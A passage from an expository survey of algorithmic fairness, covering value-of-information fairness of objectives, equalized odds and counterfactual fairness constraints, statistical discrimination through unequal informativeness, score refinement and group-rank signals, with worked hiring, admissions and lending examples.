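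The repaired parental-leave objective is VoI-fair but fails the graphical criterion. It depends directly on leave through the adjustment, so its graph has an extra arrow from leave to the objective and two open paths instead of one. The effects along these paths cancel out, but a graph does not show the sizes of effects. The graphical criterion is therefore sufficient for VoI-fairness but not necessary. The definition of VoI-fairness depends only on probabilities, so it does not require a graph. Jørgensen and colleagues also estimate the value of *S* directly from data, for example in predicting reoffending.

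### A biased performance score

In the parental-leave example, the objective measures something real that the protected attribute happens to affect. An objective can also contain human prejudice. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to hire the people who will get the best performance scores after a year. The score combines the recovery rate of the person's patients with an evaluation by colleagues, and the evaluation favours one group. *S* is 1 for people in the favoured group and −1 for the rest, and half of the applicants belong to each. With all the coefficients in the example set to 1, the quantities are:

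| Quantity | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Medical qualifications | *S* + noise |
| How much the interviewers like the applicant | *S* + noise |
| Recovery score, *M* | Qualifications + noise |
| Colleagues' evaluation, *N* | Interviewers' liking + noise |
| Performance score | *M* + *N* |

Each noise term is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In this example, the favoured group is also better qualified on average. The recovery score is the only essential feature, so the hospital may act on differences in recovery even if they correlate with group.

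Among people with the same recovery score, colleagues' evaluations average 1 in the favoured group and −1 in the other, so the expected performance score is *M* + 1 for one group and *M* − 1 for the other. Take an applicant with a recovery score of 0 who is equally likely to belong to either group. If the hospital doesn't know the group, the expected performance score is 0 and hiring gains nothing. If it does know, it hires the applicant only if they belong to the favoured group, which gives a gain of 1 with probability 0.5, so *S* is worth 0.5 for this applicant. *S* has value only at recovery scores between −1 and 1, because outside that range the hospital would make the same decision for both groups. Averaged over all applicants, *S* is worth about 0.09.

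Subtracting *S* from the performance score removes the incentive. The expected value of *M* + *N* − *S* is *M* in both groups, so a hospital that knows the recovery score gains nothing from also knowing the group.

When hiring, the hospital knows only the applicant's qualifications, interview score and *S*. Under the original objective, it hires anyone whose qualifications and interview score add up to at least 0. Under the repaired objective, the total has to be at least 1 for someone from the favoured group and at least −1 for anyone else. The policy now explicitly uses the protected attribute to correct for the bias by a known amount. Jørgensen and colleagues note that an algorithmic process makes such a correction possible because it quantifies everything, including the bias.

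Better prediction would not have helped here, because the performance scores are biased. A hospital with perfect foresight that hired exactly the people who would later have positive scores would still favour one group unfairly. This is a good reason to examine the objective as well as the policy. But the repair assumes that the whole gap in evaluations among people with the same recovery score is prejudice. If colleagues were accurately reporting a difference in, say, teamwork, the data could look the same. The hospital could know not to subtract that difference only by judging whether teamwork is essential.

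### The closest VoI-fair objective

Many objectives are VoI-fair, and some are useless. One that gives every decision the same payoff always passes, because no information can improve a decision that makes no difference. Jørgensen and colleagues propose choosing the VoI-fair objective that is closest to the original:

$$\tilde{v} \;\in\; \underset{v' \text{ VoI-fair}}{\arg\min}\;\; \sup_{\pi}\; E_{\pi}\big[(v - v')^2\big]$$

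Here *v* is the original objective, *v*′ is a candidate replacement, and *π* is any policy the decision-maker could follow. For each candidate, the rule finds the policy that gives the largest average squared difference between the candidate's payoffs and the original ones. It then selects the candidate for which this maximum is smallest.

In the hospital's case, the search can be limited to weighted sums of *S*, *N* and *M*, with a payoff of zero for anyone the hospital doesn't hire. The objectives then differ only over people it hires, so the worst case is the policy of hiring everyone. Such a sum is VoI-fair exactly when the weight on *S* is minus the weight on *N*, which cancels the bias in the evaluation. Here are four candidates and their distances from *M* + *N*:

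| Payoff from a hire | Average squared difference from *M* + *N* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| *M* | 3 |
| *M* + *N* − *S* | 1 |
| (4/3)*M* + *N* − *S* | 2/3 |

The last is the closest. Dropping the evaluation, as in the second row, loses whatever colleagues noticed apart from the person's group. Subtracting *S* keeps that information but also lowers the payoffs of the favoured group, whose recovery scores are higher on average. The extra third of *M* restores as much of the lost payoff as possible without making *S* useful again. In general, the extra weight on *M* is the original weight on *N* times the covariance of *N* and *M*, divided by the variance of *M*. Here the covariance is 1 and the variance is 3.

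The rule measures the distance between payoffs, and two payoffs can be far apart yet lead to the same decisions. Doubling the original performance score would lead to exactly the same hires, yet the average squared difference between the doubled score and the original is 8, the same as for a payoff that is always zero. Jørgensen and colleagues leave open how other measures of distance would change the answer, and say that a different one may be necessary when the decision is a number on a continuous scale.

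They also test whether an employer could find the closest VoI-fair objective from its own records. A hospital has recovery scores and evaluations only for people it has hired. They therefore simulate 10,000 applicants to a hospital that hires partly at random, so that everyone has at least a 10 per cent chance of being hired, and then resample the hires to resemble the applicants as a whole. In one version the original objective is 5*N* + 6*M*, and the closest VoI-fair objective has weights of −15 on *S*, 5 on *N* and 7.48 on *M*. The estimates average −14.98, 5.00 and 7.48 over 1,000 simulations, though the weight on *S* ranges from about −17 to −13 in nine out of ten. The method depends on the random hiring, because a hospital that had never hired anyone with a poor interview would have no records of how such people perform.

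### Using the attribute to correct biased grades

Repairing the hospital's objective led to a policy that uses *S*, but this can also happen under an objective that needed no repair. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of a college that wants to admit able students but sees only their grades and their group. The payoff from admitting someone is the person's ability, which is also the essential feature, so the objective is VoI-fair. But the grades are biased. Each equals the student's ability plus a bonus for one group or minus an equal penalty for the other.

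Suppose ability follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, and the bonus and penalty are both 0.5. A college that knows each applicant's group can undo the bias by requiring a grade of at least 0.5 from the favoured group and at least −0.5 from the other. It then admits exactly the people whose ability is at least 0. A college that sees only grades does best with a single cut-off at 0, but about 19 per cent of the favoured group then get in with an ability below 0, and about 19 per cent of the other group miss out with an ability above 0.

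*S* therefore has no value to someone who knows ability, but it is worth about 0.05 per applicant to a college that knows only grades. Jørgensen and colleagues think the college is right to use *S* in this case, and they find the single cut-off unacceptable. Their proposal permits the use of *S*, which fairness through unawareness forbids. Under it, an auditor who finds that a system uses *S* has not yet shown that its objective is unfair.

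### Fair objectives with unfair results

Jørgensen and colleagues treat VoI-fairness as a condition that an objective should meet, not as a guarantee. They give several cases in which an objective meets it but the resulting decisions still look wrong. The simplest is a hospital that prefers unqualified doctors. If medical qualifications are the essential feature, an objective that rewards low qualifications passes, because it depends on nothing else.

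Other cases arise from poor data. Suppose the college's two groups of applicants are equally able and their grades are unbiased, but one group's grades are noisier. The payoff from admitting someone is now their ability minus 1, so the college should admit people whose expected ability is at least 1. Ability has a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 1 in one group and 2 in the other. Noisier grades are weaker evidence, so the best estimate of ability is half the grade in the first group and a third in the second. The college therefore requires a grade of 2 from the first group and 3 from the second, and admits about 8 per cent of the first group and 4 per cent of the second.

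Jørgensen and colleagues find this policy intuitively unfair but are not sure that the college could do better with the same data. They measure the size of each mistake by its *undesert*, which is the amount by which the payoff falls below zero for someone the college admits, or the payoff the college would have gained by admitting someone it rejects. A policy that maximises a VoI-fair objective of this form also minimises average undesert. If the policy may use *S*, it minimises average undesert within each group separately, though one group may still suffer larger mistakes than the other. They favour collecting better grade data for the second group.

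Data can be bad enough to make the best policy almost arbitrary. In another of their examples, above-average students in one group receive the grade of a student equally far below average. A grade of −1 in that group is equally likely to belong to a student with an ability of 1 or −1. Expected ability is zero at every grade, so rejecting the whole group and admitting all of it are both optimal.

An example about physical strength is more awkward for the claim that proxies need no policing. An employer treats strength as essential, so an objective that rewards only strength is VoI-fair. But the employer can see only each applicant's hair length, which is related to strength because both are related to sex. The best policy is to hire by hair length, so the employer uses a proxy for sex even though the objective passes the test.

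The incentive to infer sex returns because the employer doesn't know the essential feature and has to guess it. An employer who measured strength directly would gain nothing from hair length or any other proxy. So when an objective depends only on *F* and the decision, proxies have no value if the system sees *F*. If the system sees only imperfect evidence about *F*, the protected attribute may again help it estimate *F*. This leads to a welcome correction in the biased-grades example but to the kind of proxy discrimination the proposal is meant to prevent here, and one can distinguish the two only by examining the resulting policy. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore advise checking the best policy under a VoI-fair objective before using it. If it seems unacceptable, they suggest looking for better data or reconsidering the objective or the choice of essential features.

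Jørgensen and colleagues support the approach mainly with such examples. They say they know of no case in which it recommends an intuitively unfair policy while an existing definition of fairness would select an intuitively fair one, and no intuitively fair policy that it rules out. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues support this way of testing definitions, recommending that a definition be revised if its implications in concrete cases are counterintuitive, but that it guide decisions where intuitions are uncertain. The record is less impressive than it sounds, though, because the essential features are chosen partly by intuition, and a defender who can revise them after seeing the result will rarely have to concede a counterexample. In the strength example, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that a reader who objects to hiring by hair length may not really consider strength essential. If nothing is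 essential, the closest VoI-fair objective subtracts the average difference in strength between the sexes, and hair length loses its value.

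## The case for constraining decisions

An employer who rejects an applicant for having long hair may have a VoI-fair objective, but that doesn't help the applicant. Objectives affect people only through the decisions they lead to, so many fairness researchers test the decisions instead. They compare how a system treats different groups and require some form of equality.

American law sometimes takes a similar approach. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) describes *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a company that promoted only employees with a high school diploma. The rule excluded many Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job. The Court found the rule illegal regardless of the company's motive. The rule would have been lawful if the job had required a diploma, so the case doesn't support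 a ban on every difference between groups.

Outsiders can also check decisions more easily than objectives. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call a test *oblivious* if it needs only the prediction or decision about each person and that person's actual outcome and protected attribute. A regulator with these records could run the test without seeing the model, its inputs or its training data. Hardt and colleagues point out that this is often the only kind of test possible, because companies keep the rest private.

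A constraint can also limit the harm from a bad objective. Suppose a lender's system approves 80 per cent of the men who would repay but only 60 per cent of the women who would, along with 20 per cent of the people in each group who would default. The lender can leave the system as it is and add a final step that approves, at random, about 73 per cent of the men the system accepts and 7 per cent of the men it rejects. The approval rate for men who would repay then falls to 60 per cent, matching the women's, while the rate for men who would default stays at 20 per cent. Hardt and colleagues show how to find the best adjustment of this kind for any trained system, whatever objective produced it. Turning away creditworthy men at random is crude and costs the lender money. Hardt and colleagues see that cost as an advantage, because the lender can recover the loss by getting better at recognising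 which women will repay.

### Three constraints

*Demographic parity* requires the decision to be independent of the protected attribute. A college, for example, must admit the same share of each group's applicants. *Equalized odds* requires this independence among people with the same actual outcome. A lender must approve the same share of each group among people who would repay, and likewise among people who would default. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed a condition on individuals, also called counterfactual fairness. It requires a person's chance of each decision to be the same as it would have been if they had belonged to another group.

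Demographic parity has well-known problems. A college could satisfy it by admitting the ablest applicants from one group and the least able from the other. It also rules out perfect prediction whenever outcome rates differ between groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate the harm with diabetes screening, which they consider worthwhile for anyone whose risk is at least 1.5 per cent. In their American data, 81 per cent of Asian adults and 69 per cent of White adults meet that threshold. Screening 75 per cent of each group would require a cut-off of 2.2 per cent for Asian adults and 1 per cent for White adults. Some Asian adults would then miss a worthwhile test, and some White adults would be tested unnecessarily.

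Equalized odds always allows perfect prediction, so its value depends on how good the recorded outcomes are. If the hospital in the earlier example perfectly predicted its prejudiced performance scores and hired exactly the people with positive scores, it would satisfy equalized odds with respect to whether a score is positive. The constraint would not protect anyone from the prejudice, because the same biased score defines both the objective and the constraint. Demographic parity and counterfactual fairness don't use the outcome, so they avoid this problem.

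### Equalized odds with a bad objective

Jørgensen and colleagues object that a constraint doesn't change the system's incentive. They imagine a college that sees the ability and group of every applicant. The applicants fall into two equally large groups, and ability follows a bell curve with mean 0 in both, with variance 1 in the favoured group and 2 in the other. The college gains 0.5 from admitting someone in the favoured group, loses 0.5 from admitting anyone else, and places no value on ability. Without a constraint, it admits only the favoured group, and all of it.

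Now impose equalized odds, with ability as the outcome. Applicants with the same ability must have the same chance of admission, whichever group they belong to. The college can therefore choose only which levels of ability to admit, and it gains from admitting a level *a* if more of the applicants at that level belong to the favoured group. Because the groups are the same size, this means comparing their densities:

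$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-a^2/2} \;>\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi}}\,e^{-a^2/4}$$

Multiplying both sides by √(4π) and by *e* to the power *a*²/2 gives √2 > *e* to the power *a*²/4. Taking logarithms gives *a*² < 2 ln 2, so the college admits people whose ability is between about −1.18 and 1.18.

The college now uses ability as a proxy for group. It rejects its ablest applicants along with its weakest, because the group with the larger variance is more common at both extremes. It still admits 76 per cent of the favoured group and 59 per cent of the other. Its expected payoff is about 0.04 per applicant, down from 0.25 before the constraint.

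Testing the objective would have caught this before the college admitted anyone. To a college that knows ability, also knowing the group is worth about 0.21 per applicant, so the objective is not VoI-fair relative to ability. Repairing the objective is harder, because the closest VoI-fair objective among weighted sums of the original payoff and ability, as in the hospital example, gives a payoff of zero for every applicant. Ability is uncorrelated with group here, so giving it any weight would move the new objective further from the old one. Someone would have to decide that the college should value ability and write a new objective.

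### Counterfactual fairness with a good objective

Counterfactual fairness can cause problems even when the objective is VoI-fair. Jørgensen and colleagues return to the college that wants able students but sees only their group and their grades, which are biased in favour of one group. This time the grades also contain random noise. Each applicant has one noise term for their actual grade and another for the grade they would have received in the other group. The two terms may be correlated, but neither determines the other, so an applicant with any given grade could have received any other grade in the other group.

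A counterfactually fair policy must therefore ignore grades. The argument is simplest with finitely many possible grades, because some combination of group and grade then has the highest chance of admission. Counterfactual fairness requires this chance to equal an average of the chances at all the grades these applicants might have received in the other group. An average can equal the highest chance only if every chance in it is equally high, so everyone in the other group must have the highest chance too. The same reasoning, starting from the other group, shows that everyone in the first group also has this chance, so the college must admit everyone, admit nobody or hold a lottery.

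*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives this argument and a more general theorem. Jørgensen and colleagues apply a version of the result to bell-curve grades. If the bias is half a point in each direction and ability and noise both have a variance of 1, the people admitted under the best policy have an average ability of about 0.56, compared with 0 under a lottery.

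The result depends on uncertainty about the grade each applicant would have had in the other group. If belonging to the other group would have changed every applicant's grade by exactly one point, setting the two groups' cut-offs one point apart would be counterfactually fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare.

The same constraint can also be too weak. In the parental-leave example, whether someone will take leave has no effect on their application. Changing their leave status would therefore not change the application or the hiring decision, so every policy based on the application is counterfactually fair. This includes a policy that rejects applicants whose age and gender suggest they will take leave.

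### When everyone would prefer another policy

The examples so far are artificial, and a defender of constraints might hope that real cases are kinder. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a general result that makes this less likely, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who include most of the same people, develop it further. It concerns a college with limited places whose admissions committee cares about graduation and diversity but disagrees about their relative importance. Each member values admitting an applicant at

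$$u(x) \;=\; \Pr(\text{would graduate if admitted} \mid x) \;+\; \lambda \cdot 1[\text{applicant is in the target group}]$$

where *x* is what the college knows about the applicant, and *λ* is zero or positive and differs between members. A policy is *strongly Pareto-dominated* if the college could adopt another policy that every member strictly prefers. They prove that this is true of almost every policy-making situation in which the college has to satisfy equalized odds, with graduation if admitted as the outcome. They reach similar conclusions for counterfactual fairness and several of its variants.

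Members rank applicants within a group in the same way, so any undominated policy must have a cut-off for each group. With two groups, the college has two cut-offs to choose. The number of places sets one condition, because it fixes one cut-off once the college has chosen the other. Equalized odds adds two more, one for people who would graduate and one for people who wouldn't. Two cut-offs can meet all three conditions only by coincidence, for example if the two groups are exactly alike. Demographic parity adds only one condition to the number of places, so a policy that satisfies it may be undominated.

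The theorem has several assumptions:

- Everyone agrees which applicants would be worth admitting if places were unlimited, and how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree only about how to compare applicants from different groups.
- The value of admitting someone depends only on what the college knows when it decides. Corbett-Davies and colleagues leave the general case, in which it also depends on the later outcome, as an open problem.
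- The values vary continuously, with no large cluster of applicants who are worth exactly the same.
- "Almost every" refers to the possible distributions of applicants' characteristics and outcomes. Exceptions exist, but a small change to the distribution would usually remove them.

The theorem doesn't quantify the loss a constraint causes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimate that loss for one real programme, using synthetic data that closely mirror a hospital's records. The programme gives extra care to patients with complex needs and has about 1,000 places for nearly 50,000 patients. If the hospital enrols the patients most likely to have high medical costs, 758 of those enrolled turn out to have high costs and 205 are Black. If it must also miss the same share of high-cost patients in each racial group, the numbers fall to 747 and 113. Black patients in these data more often have high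 costs, and the unconstrained policy misses a smaller share of those who do, so equalising the shares means setting a higher risk threshold for Black patients. Among women aged 25 to 34 the pattern is reversed, and the same constraint increases the number of Black patients enrolled.

This case also supports looking at the objective. At the same predicted cost, Black patients are more likely to have five or more chronic conditions, probably because they have had worse access to care. Equalising errors in predicting cost doesn't correct this. Two proposals would change the objective instead. Obermeyer and colleagues, who studied the programme in 2019, suggested predicting health. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think the hospital could do better still by giving priority to the patients whose health the programme would improve most.

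Changing the objective can also avoid Pareto domination. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants and 50,000 places, Jørgensen and colleagues make a college's objective VoI-fair relative to a mathematics test score by giving minority applicants an advantage equivalent to a 7-percentage-point higher chance of graduating. The college then admits 2,057 more minority applicants, and 394 more minority students graduate, but 97 fewer students graduate overall. This policy is best for a committee member with *λ* = 0.07, so no other policy could be better for everyone.

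### Using both approaches

Defenders of constraints can reply that the bad college still treats people better with equalized odds than without it. The constraint raises the other group's admission rate from zero to 59 per cent and gives equally able applicants the same chance of admission. The example shows only that equalized odds is insufficient, not that it is useless. The lottery result is a stronger objection, but it applies only to counterfactual fairness.

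The Pareto theorem also has limited relevance to a bad objective. It assumes that everyone wants graduates and nobody objects to diversity, so it describes what a well-meaning committee loses under a constraint. It does not cover a college that values only membership of the favoured group, which is the sort people most want to constrain. It also leaves out anyone who values equal treatment for its own sake. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that someone might hold this view on principle, or might think fair procedures build trust and so lead to better results later.

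Testing the objective also does not protect against unfair decisions if training fails to find a good policy. A college with a VoI-fair objective but few records from one group may misread that group's grades and reject able applicants from it. The objective would still pass the test, but comparing admission rates among equally able applicants could reveal the problem. Jørgensen and colleagues list as an open question how much unfairness comes from poor policies rather than unfair objectives.

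A college could mathematically maximise a VoI-fair objective subject to a constraint, but Jørgensen and colleagues advise against it because a constraint can do harm even when the objective is good. In their earlier example, two groups are equally able but the second has noisier grades. If the college must use a cut-off for each group, it can satisfy equalized odds only by admitting everyone or nobody, because noisier grades make the chance of admission rise more slowly with ability. Of these two options, admitting nobody is better. Alternatively, the college could add random noise to the first group's grades until both groups' grades were equally noisy. This would cut the first group's admission rate from about 8 per cent to 4 per cent without helping anyone in the second.

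A more promising combination is to test the objective before training and use the constraints afterwards as warning signs. In the noisy-grades example, unequal admission rates among equally able applicants would lead an auditor to the poor grade data, and the college could then collect better data. The auditor would need to look beyond the decisions to find the cause. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can produce identical records of decisions, outcomes and groups even though people might judge one fair and the other unfair. An oblivious test, which uses only those records, can't tell them apart.

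## The case for looking at the information about each group

In the noisy-grades example, the college has a VoI-fair objective and makes the best decisions it can with its data, yet one group does worse because its grades are weaker evidence of ability. Economists who study discrimination have long been interested in cases like this. Earlier sections used Blackwell's order to compare a person's file with the same file plus the protected attribute, whereas these economists use it to compare one group's files with another's and see which reveal more about skill.

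These comparisons can disagree. Suppose half of the women and half of the men who take the aptitude test suit office work, and the rest suit field work. The test works as before for men, but for a random half of the women it malfunctions and reads "unclear" whatever their skills. An "office" result still means a 6/7 chance that a recruit of either sex suits office work, and "unclear" still means an even chance. An employer who has the result therefore learns nothing more about skill from the recruit's sex. But the women's results are a garbling of the men's, so they are less informative.

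The college with biased grades is the opposite case. Knowing an applicant's group is valuable there because the college can then remove the half-point bonus or penalty. The corrected grades reveal ability perfectly in both groups, so neither group's grades are more informative than the other's.

### Equal skill and unequal pay

Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness*, show that Blackwell's theorem describes when unequal information leads to unequal pay. Their model follows Phelps (1972) and Aigner and Cain (1977). A worker produces a surplus that depends on the worker's skill and the task. The firm can't see skill, so it estimates it from traits such as test scores and references, then assigns the worker to the task with the highest expected surplus. Competition forces the firm to pay the worker all of that expected surplus. Firms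 know the true probabilities and care only about surplus, and the two groups of workers have the same mix of skills.

Each firm is then a decision problem in which skill is the state, the task is the action and average pay is the best attainable expected payoff. The theorem has three consequences for any two such groups:

- If one group's traits are strictly less informative, every firm pays that group the same or less on average, and at least one firm pays it less. Escudé and colleagues call this *systematic* discrimination, and it occurs in no other case.
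- If neither group's traits are at least as informative as the other's, some firms pay one group less and other firms pay the other group less. This is *unsystematic* discrimination.
- Average pay is equal at every firm only if firms' posteriors about skill have the same distribution in both groups.

If we treat the payoffs in the earlier table of office, general and field posts as surplus, the employer pays men 2.25 on average and women 2.125. Concealing the recruits' sex would not close this gap, because each test result means the same thing for both sexes and the employer already ignores sex. Women earn less because they get fewer of the clear results that lead to a well-matched post.

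For an unsystematic case, suppose that men take the office exercise and women take the field exercise, the two exercises from earlier that Blackwell's order does not rank. The employer in the table pays men 2.25 and women 2.125. A firm that has all the same posts except the office one pays men 2 and women 2.125.

Comparing average pay misses some unequal treatment. A firm that offers only the office post has no placement decision to improve, so with the original aptitude test it pays both groups 1.5 on average. But men who suit office work earn about 2.04, while equally suited women earn about 1.77, because the firm is less sure of the women's aptitude. Women who suit field work earn correspondingly more than men who do. By the model's definition this firm does not discriminate, even though it pays equally suited men and women differently.

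### Whether discrimination is inevitable

Chambers and Echenique, who introduced this version of the model in 2021, proved that a set of traits rules out discrimination only if the mix of skills in a group determines how common each trait is in that group. Suppose the aptitude test had only two results, "office" and "field", which meant a 6/7 and a 1/7 chance of suiting office work in every group. A group split evenly between the two kinds of worker would have to get each result half the time, because the posteriors must average to one half. With "unclear" as a third possible result, one such group can get it more often than another, so the traits no longer rule out discrimination.

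Escudé and colleagues call their own interpretation of this result "dismal". When the condition holds, two groups with the same skills cannot differ in their traits, so there are no two groups to discriminate between. Discrimination is inevitable in the sense that whenever two equally skilled groups do differ in how their traits reveal skill, some firm pays one of them less.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it takes the difference in information as given and does not imply that the difference is impossible to remove. It also covers every possible firm, so the firm that pays one group less may be contrived, or the pay gap may be tiny. Systematic discrimination is more worrying in practice, because the less informative group cannot do better by moving to another firm.

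Chambers and Echenique had also argued that economists were wrong to focus on informativeness, since discrimination can arise when neither group's traits are more informative than the other's. Escudé and colleagues agree that this can happen, but argue that informativeness still explains who is at risk, because a group avoids discrimination at every firm only if its traits are at least as informative as the other group's.

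### When interviews cost money

Unequal information can also keep people from being considered at all. In an extension of the model, a firm at first sees only which group an applicant belongs to. It must pay for an interview to learn the applicant's traits, and then decides whether to hire the applicant. The firm keeps a fixed share of any surplus, so it interviews members of a group only if its share of the expected surplus exceeds the cost of the interview.

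Suppose the employer in the table keeps a tenth of the surplus, the aptitude test serves as the interview, and each interview costs 0.22. The employer expects to keep 0.225 from a man and 0.2125 from a woman, so it interviews every man and no women, even though the groups are equally skilled and their expected surplus differs by only about 6 per cent.

Escudé and colleagues prove that the same condition applies to interviews and to pay. If interviews have any positive cost, one group's traits are strictly less informative than another's exactly when every firm that excludes the better-measured group from interviews also excludes the worse-measured group, and at least one firm excludes only the worse-measured group. If interviews are free, a firm excludes a group only when no interview result could make any member of that group worth hiring. A different ranking, which orders more pairs of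 groups, then replaces Blackwell's.

This form of discrimination is hard to correct from a firm's own records. A firm that never interviews women collects no evidence about them, so its later decisions would not show whether the women it ignored were as skilled as the men it hired.

### Mistaken beliefs about a group

The results so far assume that firms know the true mix of skills in each group. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2026), in *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination*, drop this assumption and find that better information can then lower a group's pay.

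In their example, a firm has two tasks. In the demanding task, a skilled worker produces 1 and an unskilled worker produces 0. In the safer task, they produce 0.75 and 0.25. The firm starts with no information about individual workers and then learns everyone's skill. Part of the resulting change in average pay comes from correcting the firm's belief about the group, with everyone kept in the same task, and the rest comes from giving workers more suitable tasks.

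| | Underrated group | Overrated group |
|---|---|---|
| True share of skilled workers | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Share the firm believes are skilled | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Average pay without information | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Effect of correcting the belief | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| Effect of better placement | +0.1875 | +0.1875 |
| Average pay with full information | 0.8125 | 0.4375 |

The placement effect is never negative, because the firm could ignore the new information. Correcting the belief has a positive or zero effect for an underrated group and a negative or zero effect for an overrated one, provided that skilled workers are better at every task and that better results indicate higher skill. A group with more informative traits can therefore earn less than an equally skilled group that firms overrate and know little about. If firms underrate the worse-measured group and rate it no higher than the other group,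 the original conclusion holds, and the better-measured group earns at least as much.

Escudé and colleagues show that more information about everyone can widen a pay gap that comes from mistaken beliefs. Suppose half the workers in each of two groups are skilled, but firms believe the share is three-quarters in one group and one-quarter in the other. A firm has a simple task, worth 1 from a skilled worker and 0 from an unskilled one, and a risky task, worth 4 from a skilled worker and −4 from an unskilled one. Without any test, the gap in average pay is 1.75. A test that is right 70 per cent of the time reduces it to 1.50, one that is right 80 per cent of the time brings it back up to 1.58, and a perfect test removes it. The gap grows between 70 and 80 per cent because the firm uses the results to sort the overrated group between the two tasks, but still gives everyone in the underrated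 group the simple task.

A regulator who requires better tests or introduces algorithmic screening could therefore widen a pay gap for a while, even as the screening places workers better. To predict the outcome, the regulator would need to know both which group has the less informative files and whether employers overrate or underrate each group.

### Unequal grades

The noisy-grades example is similar, but the decision is about college admission instead of pay. The college admits only people whose expected ability is at least 1. The noise in grades has a variance of 1 for the first group and 2 for the second, so the college requires a grade of 2 from the first group and 3 from the second. It admits 7.9 per cent of the first group and 4.2 per cent of the second.

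If the college could see ability directly, it would admit 15.9 per cent of each group. Noise lowers the admission rate for both groups, but more for the second. An applicant with an ability of 2 has a 50 per cent chance of admission in the first group and 24 per cent in the second.

Comparing the two groups' grades reveals this problem, while testing the objective does not. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to the first group's grades would make them exactly as informative as the second group's, so the second group's grades are a garbling of the first group's. By Blackwell's theorem, no college that cares only about ability can gain more per applicant from the second group than from the first. This college gains about 0.025 per applicant from the first group and 0.010 from the second.

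However, the theorem does not rank admission rates. If the college lowered its cutoff to an expected ability of −1, it would admit 92 per cent of the first group and 96 per cent of the second. Noisy grades keep estimates close to the average, which hurts a group when the cutoff is high and helps it when the cutoff is low. In the pay model the two measures coincide because workers receive the surplus they produce. College and loan applicants are either accepted or rejected, so a less informative file can sometimes help a weak applicant.

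Jørgensen and colleagues give a version in which the second group makes up only 1 per cent of applicants. They would like admission rates to be equal, since the groups are equally able, but they doubt that the college should force this through a constraint. The college would then have to admit people who are probably unqualified or reject people who are probably qualified. They write that it may be too late by the time the college chooses a policy, and that it would be better to make the second group's grades less noisy.

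### Better data for the worse-measured group

In *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019), Garg, Kim and Reingold make a general case for this remedy. They consider a lender whose credit scores are *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, 70 per cent of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 will repay. The lender approves anyone with a score above 0.7. Half of each group will repay, but everyone in one group has a score of 0 or 1, while everyone in the other has a score of 0.5. The lender therefore approves all the creditworthy people in the first group and nobody in the second. Lowering the cut-off for the second group would not help the lender find its creditworthy members, because everyone in that group has the same score.

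Garg and colleagues call a new set of calibrated scores a *refinement* of the old set if, among people who shared an old score, the new scores average to that old score. For example, if everyone in a group scored 0.5, giving half of them 0.3 and the other half 0.7 is a refinement, provided the new scores are accurate. Blackwell's order requires the same kind of spreading, as Garg and colleagues note. For any fixed number of approvals, refined scores let the lender approve at least as many people who will repay and no more who will default.

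A measure of total information would not be a safe substitute for refinement. Garg and colleagues compare two sets of scores for the same population. One gives 60 per cent of people a score of 1/3 and the rest 3/4. The other gives a quarter of people a score of 0 and the rest 2/3. The second set leaves less uncertainty overall, but a lender with a cut-off of 0.7 would approve nobody under it and 40 per cent of people under the first. The extra information is about people the lender would reject anyway. Refinement must also hold within each group, since scores can improve for the population as a whole while losing all their information about a minority.

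The main theorem covers a lender or regulator who maximises profit, minimises the gap between groups or maximises the benefit to a disadvantaged group, subject to limits on the other two. Refining the scores within both groups never makes the best attainable result worse. This holds whether the gap is in approval rates overall, among people who would repay or among people who would default.

The theorem is about which outcomes become possible, and a lender that only wants profit may not choose the ones that narrow the gap between groups. Suppose everyone in both groups starts with a score of 0.5, so the lender approves nobody. If it then buys perfect data on one group, it will approve half of that group and still nobody in the other. The new data count as a refinement, but they open a gap of 50 percentage points in approval rates. Better data reliably help the worse-measured group only if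 they are about that group, or if the lender also faces a limit on the gap.

Which data the lender should collect depends on why the information is unequal. If the available features are poor predictors for one group, the lender needs different features. If there are too few records from that group, it needs more of them. If fitting the majority during training reduced accuracy for that group, the lender needs to retrain the model. The group's outcomes may also be inherently harder to predict. Garg and colleagues point out that finding a better predictor would refute this last explanation, but no data can confirm it.

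### Signals that hide the protected attribute

Another approach is to change what the decision-maker sees. Strack and Yang (2023), in *Privacy Preserving Signals*, study how informative a signal can be if it reveals nothing about a protected attribute, even indirectly. The main tool is a person's rank within their own group. A lender could predict each applicant's chance of repaying from any data, including race, and then base its decision only on whether the applicant is in, for example, the top tenth of their racial group. Each rank is as common in one group as in another, so a rank reveals nothing about race.

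Someone could also pair the ranks differently, for example by giving the top of one group the same label as the bottom of another. Strack and Yang prove that every signal that hides the attribute is a garbling of some such arrangement, and that no such signal is strictly more informative than any of these arrangements. There is usually no single best arrangement, but plain ranks are best if the decision-maker's payoff doesn't depend on the attribute and either the outcome is yes or no or the payoff rises linearly with the quantity being predicted.

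This approach is attractive to a regulator because it requires no knowledge of the lender's objective. The regulator can let the lender use any data and any algorithm, require the lender to convert its predictions into ranks within each group, and then check that its decisions are independent of group. The lender may also compute these ranks separately among people with the same credit history or employment status, if the regulator considers those legitimate grounds for a difference. Someone must hold data on the protected attribute to compute the ranks.

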